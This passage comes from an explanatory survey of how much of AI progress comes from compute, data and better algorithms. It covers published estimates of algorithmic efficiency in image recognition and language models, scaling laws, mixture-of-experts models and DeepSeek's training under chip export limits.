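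The best network trained for 114.5 hours on one graphics card, which ran the main calculations 40 times faster than a conventional processor. The same training would have taken roughly six months on that processor. In 1998, when researchers first tried such networks on these digits, processors were at least 20 times slower, so the training would have taken about ten years. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

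Better hardware did not help as much with photographs. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks on graphics cards that included the GTX 580, later used to train AlexNet. One of their tests was CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs with 50,000 training images. Shifting the training images slightly at random, which took little extra computation and gave the networks more varied examples, lowered the error from 28.9% to 20.3%. Tripling the number of filters per layer lowered it only to 19.5% and made each pass through the data almost five times slower, and adding still more filters didn't help, so these networks were limited more by data than by computing power.

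By early 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber had built a system that made half as many errors as people did at recognising traffic signs (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2012). They estimated that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics cards gave a further speedup of 50 to 100 times.

By January 2011 the Swiss group had the graphics cards and the neural networks, and ImageNet contestants had been using the data since 2010. Krizhevsky and colleagues combined all three and added dropout. The contest's training images contained, in total, more than a thousand times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, enough to make a much larger network worthwhile. For most of the previous twenty years, researchers had neither the hardware nor the data, and few would have made much progress with only one of them.

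New insights helped too. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and added modern techniques such as dropout. He reduced its error by more than half without any more data or compute.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, uses the history of neural networks to argue that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. She calls the years before 2012 the "lost decades" of neural networks.

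Conventional processors are poorly suited to the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on, because all the data has to pass through one narrow channel between processor and memory. Engineers built specialised AI machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most were designed for LISP and Prolog, languages used by researchers who wrote logical rules by hand. A few chips were meant for neural networks, but they had too few buyers to pay for further development. Video games eventually created a mass market for a chip that could do many simple calculations at once.

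Hooker worries that the same thing is now happening to other ideas. Chip designers have optimised their products for today's neural networks, and a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Her example is the capsule network, which was meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than convolutional networks. It runs reasonably well on conventional processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs.

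The history before 2012 supports Hooker's thesis quite well, since few people will pursue an idea that takes ten years to test. But the lack of data is a rival explanation. With a GPU in 1995, researchers would have built better digit readers, but they could not have built ImageNet, which needed the web and cheap online labour.

Capsule networks are weaker evidence. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks have not caught on even for small problems, where an ordinary processor is fast enough, so they may not be good enough.

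One can also object that suiting the hardware is part of what makes an algorithm good. An algorithm that can divide its work among thousands of cores will benefit more from cheap computation, which is Sutton's criterion for the methods that last. The word "lottery" fits 2012, when the right chips existed because of video games. It also fits PDHG, the optimisation method that became competitive once solvers ran it on GPUs. It fits less well now that companies design chips for neural networks. However, that strengthens Hooker's practical concern, because a new idea has to compete with one that already has chips designed for it.

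### Reaching AlexNet's level with less compute

After 2012, researchers could use AlexNet as a fixed standard for measuring algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained later networks from scratch until they matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, and counted the operations each needed. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have gained a factor of about 11 over the same seven years.

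| Network | Reduction in passes through the images | Reduction in compute per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it still came out ahead.

The factor of 44 depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the networks adjusted their parameters over the course of training, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They counted only the final training run, so the figure excludes the compute for the automated search that tried many networks to arrive at EfficientNet's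 design.

They think, however, that 44 probably understates total algorithmic progress in image recognition, because it leaves out the compute that AlexNet itself saved. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to reach the same accuracy might have needed an astronomical amount. For example, they guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. The first system to do something new may therefore represent a larger algorithmic gain than all the later efficiency improvements combined.

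The comparison with Moore's law also leaves out spending. Algorithms contributed a 44-fold gain and chips an 11-fold gain, so algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain on a log scale. But the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, mostly because developers used more chips for longer. Hernandez and Brown multiply this by the 25-fold algorithmic gain up to 2018 and get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute". Algorithms account for only 20% of that increase on a log scale.

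### Dividing the credit between compute, data and algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the contributions from published results instead of retraining old networks. They collected the accuracy, compute and number of training images for 124 models tested on ImageNet, and fitted the formula

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C stands for effective compute, which increases with the logarithm of the actual compute and with the year of publication. D does the same for data. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a shortage of data limits accuracy however much compute a model uses.

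In the fitted formula, one year of better algorithms raised C about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8 would have. After refitting the formula to resampled data, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The slow end of that range is no faster than Moore's law. Algorithms that made better use of data contributed much less, and their effect was not statistically significant.

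To divide up the credit, they used Shapley values, which avoid the problem that the shares depend on which upgrade comes first. One calculates each factor's contribution for every possible order of upgrades and takes the average. For the SAT solvers of 1999 and 2019, where hardware's share was 16% in one order and 73% in the other, this method gives 45%. These are some of the results for image recognition:

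| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-H/14 (2020) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ViT-e (2022) | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed most in the early years, when everyone trained on the same 1.2 million images, and compute and data mattered more later.

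Averaging over all orders gives a single answer but doesn't remove the ambiguity. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and for 88% accuracy about every three weeks. Older methods could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of compute, so nearly all of that gain counts as algorithmic. The formula uses a constant rate of progress because the data are too sparse to show whether progress sped up or slowed down. Later studies applied similar methods to language models.

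### The Vision Transformer

The ViT models in the table are Vision Transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in 2020. The researchers applied the Transformer from language models to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them like the words of a sentence. Any square can influence any other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

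Google's researchers found that Vision Transformers were less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but more accurate when both were trained on about 300 million. On the larger set, Vision Transformers also needed about a quarter to a half as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

The likely reason is that convolutional networks have the built-in knowledge Brooks described, that an object can appear anywhere in an image. A Vision Transformer has to learn much of this from examples, which hurts its performance when there are few examples but may help when there are many. The disadvantage is severe at a very small scale. Karpathy tried a miniature Vision Transformer with the same compute as LeCun's 1989 network, and Erdil and Besiroglu report that it performed poorly.

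The Vision Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, though the amount of data seems to matter at least as much as the amount of compute. A researcher who tried it with the data and machines of 1989 could not have discovered its advantage and would have been right to reject it.

Later work weakened the contrast. Within months, researchers at Facebook had trained competitive Vision Transformers on ImageNet alone, by distorting the images more heavily and training the models to match a convolutional network's predictions. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind trained modern convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and found that they matched Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of compute. Some of the Vision Transformer's early lead probably came from better training methods and more compute rather than its design.

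### Falling returns to scale

In 2020, Hooker questioned whether making networks bigger was still worthwhile. Her example was Inception, a family of image networks. Version 4 had almost twice as many parameters as version 3, but its accuracy on ImageNet was only about one percentage point higher. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she returned to the question of whether bigger is always better.

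In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Small language models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that need little extra training compute, such as training small models on the output of large ones.

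These comparisons are weaker evidence against the importance of compute than they seem. Training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. Llama-3 8B had about a twentieth as many parameters as Falcon 180B but trained on about four times as much text, so it used roughly a fifth of the compute. It also came out later and benefited from better methods and data. Among models of the same generation, the bigger one usually scores higher. Llama-3 70B scored about 80% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 67% for the 8B version.

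*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) separates two reasons why a small model may do worse than a large one. Some small models are undertrained and can catch up with more training data. In other cases, the large model reaches a lower error than the small one could even with unlimited data. Hooker's examples show that the first kind of gap is common, but they don't rule out the second.

Better evidence supports her argument that scaling laws are poor guides to practical performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

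Whether returns are falling also depends on how one measures them. If every tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement, as in the lines fitted to chess and weather forecasts, then each additional operation contributes less than the one before. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* accepts that scaling has clearly worked but questions how much is gained per unit of compute. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes further, predicting that the returns will shrink until developers with small budgets almost catch up with the leaders. Their model assumes that developers keep training on the same kind of text to predict the next word, so a developer who finds another use for the compute could stay ahead for longer.

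## Training efficiency of language models

AI developers spend more on training language models than on any of the systems described so far, so the relative contributions of compute and better methods matter most here. Researchers have estimated the gain from better methods by fitting a formula to the published results of hundreds of models and by retraining small models with old and new methods. Their estimates range from less than 10-fold to more than 20,000-fold, and much of the disagreement comes from how much compute the researchers assume the models use.

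### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model is given an enormous amount of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over a test text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0, and one that always gives it 10% has a loss of 2.3. Even a perfect model would have some irreducible loss, because text is not fully predictable.

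Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law, falling by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. Changing the network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent. This was good evidence that scale matters more than the details of a Transformer's design, but it did not show that scale matters more than using a Transformer rather than another architecture.

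Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.4 times as big and only 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training over 400 models. They found that size and text should grow equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Their formula for the loss is

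L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the next term comes from the limited size of the model and the last from the limited amount of text.

DeepMind tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. According to the formula, the removable part of the loss is about 0.25 for Chinchilla and 0.29 for a model of Gopher's proportions, with most of the 0.29 due to the shortage of text. With the best balance of parameters and text, a developer could have reached 0.29 using little more than a quarter of the compute.

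*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the Chinchilla rule at about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for Gopher and GPT-3. Developers now often train small models on far more text per parameter than the rule recommends. This uses training compute less efficiently, but smaller models cost less to run.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, and the best of these was usually the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. Information about the first token must last through 99 updates to still be in memory at the hundredth.

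A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available. For each new token, it calculates which earlier ones are relevant and combines information from them directly. During training it can process every token of a passage at once, while an LSTM has to finish one before starting the next. That makes the Transformer much better suited to GPUs, but a count of operations doesn't include this benefit.

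### Fitting a formula to hundreds of models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues adapted the method Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition. They collected results on three standard test texts for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had all the necessary details. They then fitted a formula like Chinchilla's, but replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A model from 2020 is treated as if it had more parameters and were trained on more text than an identical model from 2015. The best-fitting growth rates are their estimate of algorithmic progress.

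The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. (Later writers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023.) Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years, so on a log scale algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth and compute for 58%. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for particular pairs of models. By this measure, scaling accounts for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and better methods account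 for 19%.

Nobody has observed the 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues say their data contain no example of even a 10,000-fold saving, and they warn that recent methods might do little for very small models.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises the more basic objection that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If developers with better methods use less text because they can beat their competitors without more, the fit will underestimate the value of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best developers use the most text, the fit will overestimate the value of text and attribute too little to time. In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, the method gave 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

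Whitfill also suggests that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold, because they got an exponent of about 0.04 for text, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Correcting for this would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, which is hard to believe, since experiments show a larger gain from the Transformer alone.

The exponents differ partly because Ho and colleagues mostly left out the irreducible loss, which makes a fitted curve look flatter. Kaplan and colleagues also left it out, and their experiments gave an exponent of 0.095. Comparing 0.04 with 0.095 implies that the rate is only about 2.4 times too high. Even so, correcting it would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 70-fold.

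Epoch AI, whose researchers led the study by Ho and colleagues, concedes that the objection could be devastating. In its review of similar estimates, the error bars on the yearly gain run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark scores instead of loss and also got a very wide range. It had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

### Putting old parts back into a new model

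Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides how much compute each model gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer parts with older ones. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss:

| Newer part | Purpose | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 |
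| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network where each token is in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Shapes the response of each unit | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Makes the adjustments smaller as training goes on | under 1.05 |

When researchers put back four older parts at once and left only the optimiser unchanged, efficiency fell just 1.33-fold, although the gains measured separately multiply to 3.55-fold. They compare swapping a single part to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

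At this scale, changing from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved training efficiency 7.9-fold. For improvements the experiments didn't test, published estimates give factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives 76, about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gains appear only at larger scales, so they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. These curves fit the loss above an irreducible 1.9:

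Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, each tenfold increase in its compute roughly doubles the compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM. The Transformer with four older parts had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern version's, so the refinements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

The curves imply a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute budgets. This has some independent support, as Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 network at translating English into French with 61 times less compute.

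Ho and colleagues had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold, even for the largest models. But in their formula, a Transformer reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its true advantage grew with model size, they would have attributed most of that growth to the passage of time.

The effect of the Chinchilla correction also depends on scale, though in a different way. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the factor by which following Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice increases the compute a developer needs. The factor is about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The mistake therefore wasted almost no compute at the scale of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, which helps to explain why it took two years to find. The calculation assumes that developers followed the advice, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody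 knows whether they did for many models.

They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla balance of size and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the gain on a log scale (72% and 16%). Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data or a slightly steeper curve for the Transformer could explain the gap.

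The extrapolation also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose developers had trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with no new ideas, while their compute budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable models. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would improve by 63% a year, so a 1,000-fold advantage would become 11,500-fold after five years. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at 2-fold, an improvement of 0% a year. Both figures are correct, but a developer would need the second to judge whether its methods were getting better.

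### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments used very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million, but about 19 million of those were in the embedding table, which stores 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. That left little more than a million parameters to process the text. Epoch AI calls it heroic to extrapolate from these experiments across five orders of magnitude.

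The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both designs and tried adding a second layer to the LSTM, which made it worse. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap, as happened when others found settings that made plain gradient descent nearly as good as Adam. However, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which may have helped the LSTM, since Transformers probably gain most on long passages.

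The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. If that difference varies by up to 25% in either direction from the measured value, the total gain in 2023 ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper implied a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, and much of the published commentary still uses that version's figures.

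The share of the gain that depends on scale is more robust, because the two big changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. The economists' paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that past progress favoured large scales. Experiments on models this small seem too limited to settle it, but the translation result and the Chinchilla correction both support the same conclusion.

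### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary (dense) Transformer uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some of the largest blocks with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The model can then have many more parameters while using about the same number of operations per token.

Early studies suggested that this advantage shrinks as models grow, and one predicted that dense models would do better above about a trillion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed that prediction to the use of the same amount of training text for models of every size. MoE models need longer training to do well, so this handicaps the largest ones. From more than 100 training runs that used smaller experts and varied the amount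 of text, they estimated a gain of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40-fold beyond 10²⁵.

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a lower figure from over 300 models. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. They also tested the prediction, which Gundlach and colleagues could not afford to do for the LSTM. They trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which each token used 0.85 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute.

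Some estimates are much lower. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), which treats memory as a limited resource, gives the example of a 40% saving in compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, a 1.7-fold gain. Memory is the main requirement that a FLOP count leaves out. Tian and colleagues' MoE model needed a seventh of the compute but stored almost three times as many parameters. Krajewski and colleagues' main estimates assume 64 times as many parameters in the expert blocks as a dense model would have.

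It is also unclear how strongly the gain from mixture-of-experts models depends on scale. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply that the gain grows by only about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which adding experts mainly lowers the loss curve without making it steeper.

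Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that these results strengthen the case for scale dependence, because Gundlach and colleagues counted MoE as a scale-invariant factor of 2. If the gains multiply, replacing that 2 with Tian and colleagues' 7 would raise the total gain from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold. But the better MoE designs mostly came after 2023, so they can't explain much of the progress up to then.

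### Better data or better models

Loss is a poor measure of improvements in data, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it. In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that used benchmark scores instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

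The oldest training recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an openly published model. The oldest dataset was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program trained to identify the pages that help a model most. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for 66% of the combined gain and recipes for 34%.

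The two factors multiply to 44, but the newest recipe and newest data together gained only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is about a third of the product, much as in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations. The compute savings from recipes and data are therefore evidently not independent, although their effects on scores may be. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores.

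The researchers acknowledge substantial limitations. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and some results were odd. One newer recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, and a large collection of scientific papers, code and legal texts did worse than the Reddit pages, probably because the benchmarks don't test those subjects. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data (text written by other models) and data bought from experts, both of which developers now use heavily.

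The biggest doubt is whether careful filtering helps large models as much as small ones. Every bad page does some harm to a small model because its capacity is limited, while a large model can tolerate mediocre text. A large model also needs so much text that, after strict filtering, it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering declined with compute until it was best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, better data helps less as scale increases, whereas the Transformer helps more, and the 12-fold gain is probably too high for a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the newest did better.

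Figures for a model's training compute can also leave out the compute used to produce its training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT.

### An accounting of GPT-2's successors

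In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes tried to combine these findings. He wrote it quickly, says he is no expert on the subject, and relied on the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. He counts the Transformer as one large gain and guesses that all later improvements to the learning algorithm have produced a combined gain of less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

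He checked this against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown, to which the log shares are added here:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
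| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Programs that use the chips more fully | 2.5 | 14% |

Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total, which is the only measured number. The factors are still plausible, and his factor of 5 is close to the 3.7 that Patel and Han later measured for recipes over a similar period.

Byrnes also explains how a company could in good faith arrive at a much higher rate of algorithmic progress, such as the figure of about 4-fold a year that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025. A company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, buy many more chips, and find that the larger cluster runs at only 40%. If its engineers then get it back to 60%, they may well count this as a 1.5-fold gain from better software. But if the company also counts the full capacity of the new chips as growth in compute, it has counted the same gain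 twice.

### Reasoning training

All these estimates exclude work done after pretraining, which has driven much of the recent progress. The most important method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes out long chains of reasoning, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely.

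Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to ten times as much pretraining compute. Reasoning models also write far more text for each answer, so some of this gain comes from using more compute to answer. Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress, including this kind of training, is 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. There is little public data on how much compute developers use after pretraining.

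Forethought thinks the benefit of reasoning training probably depends strongly on scale but has found no conclusive evidence. The main argument is that a model has to solve a problem sometimes before training can reinforce the solution. If a small model succeeds once in a million attempts and a larger one once in ten, a method that helps the larger model will do almost nothing for the small one. Several studies have found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. This would be difficult because the result also depends on the data and every earlier stage of training.

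### Compute against ideas

On the evidence so far, compute has contributed more than ideas to the progress of language models since 2014. With the same millionfold growth in compute, but Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 3,360-fold efficiency gain instead of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold, compute accounts for 63% of the progress on a log scale. The other 37% also depends on compute, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same improvements raise efficiency only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

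New ideas such as the Transformer still mattered. If the extrapolation is right, an LSTM would need about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match an efficient 2023 model that used 1.3 × 10²², which is roughly the size of the largest training run as of January 2025. Without the Transformer, developers would have got much less for their money, and they might not have spent nearly as much.

The Transformer also supports Sutton's prediction, since it gains more from extra compute than the LSTM does. The evidence on data fits his essay less well. In Patel and Han's experiment, the largest gains came from people choosing the training data, though nobody has yet repeated the experiment at the scale of a frontier model.

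## AI research when compute is limited

Developers use compute both to find new methods and to train their final models. A chip shortage could therefore slow progress by forcing companies to run fewer experiments and train smaller models. But it could also speed up the search for better methods, because developers who can't get more chips have a strong reason to use the ones they have efficiently.

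### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the best-known example of progress during a shortage. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed this version of the H100, which has slower connections between chips, to comply with the original rules.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, as Josephson (2025) notes in a guest essay for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Josephson credits V3's efficiency to its mixture-of-experts design, mixed-precision training and multi-head latent attention.

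DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design is probably the main reason it took fewer GPU-hours to train than Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed about an eleventh as many operations. It took about an eleventh as many GPU-hours, so the design could account for the whole difference.

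In mixed-precision training, the chips do most multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and use more precise numbers only where rounding errors would do harm. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and the chips can process about twice as many per second. Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model writes text. A Transformer normally stores a long list of numbers for every earlier token, but DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version.

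DeepSeek's engineers also arranged the training so that chips could keep calculating while data moved between them. This made up for the H800's slow connections and is the clearest case of the shortage prompting an invention. The mixture-of-experts design is a weaker case, because Google researchers had used it in language models by 2017.

DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of V3's training run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. According to the report, this excludes earlier research and experiments, which can be far larger than the final run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and a later estimate of similar ratios at Chinese companies. If V3's ratio was also 10%, developing it took about 28 million GPU-hours, or $56 million at the same rental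 price, excluding salaries.

In 2025, DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on the reasoning training that produced its R1 model. That figure excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 started from.

DeepSeek describes the shortage as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. The technical report for V3.2, from December 2025, presents a new attention method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. But DeepSeek acknowledges in the report that the model knows less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute, and says it plans to use more.

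DeepSeek's record is good evidence that skilled engineers can get much more out of restricted hardware. It doesn't show whether the same engineers would have found more or fewer ideas with plenty of chips. DeepSeek also wasn't short of compute by most people's standards. The final training run of its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which was a fourteenth of the largest run as of January 2025 but ten times as much as GPT-3's.

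### Improvements that need large models

Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most useful techniques work best at large scale, so the company's success doesn't make compute less important. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab call an improvement compute-independent if it helps both small and larger models, perhaps larger ones more. A compute-dependent improvement helps only when there is a lot of compute, and does little for small models or even harms them.

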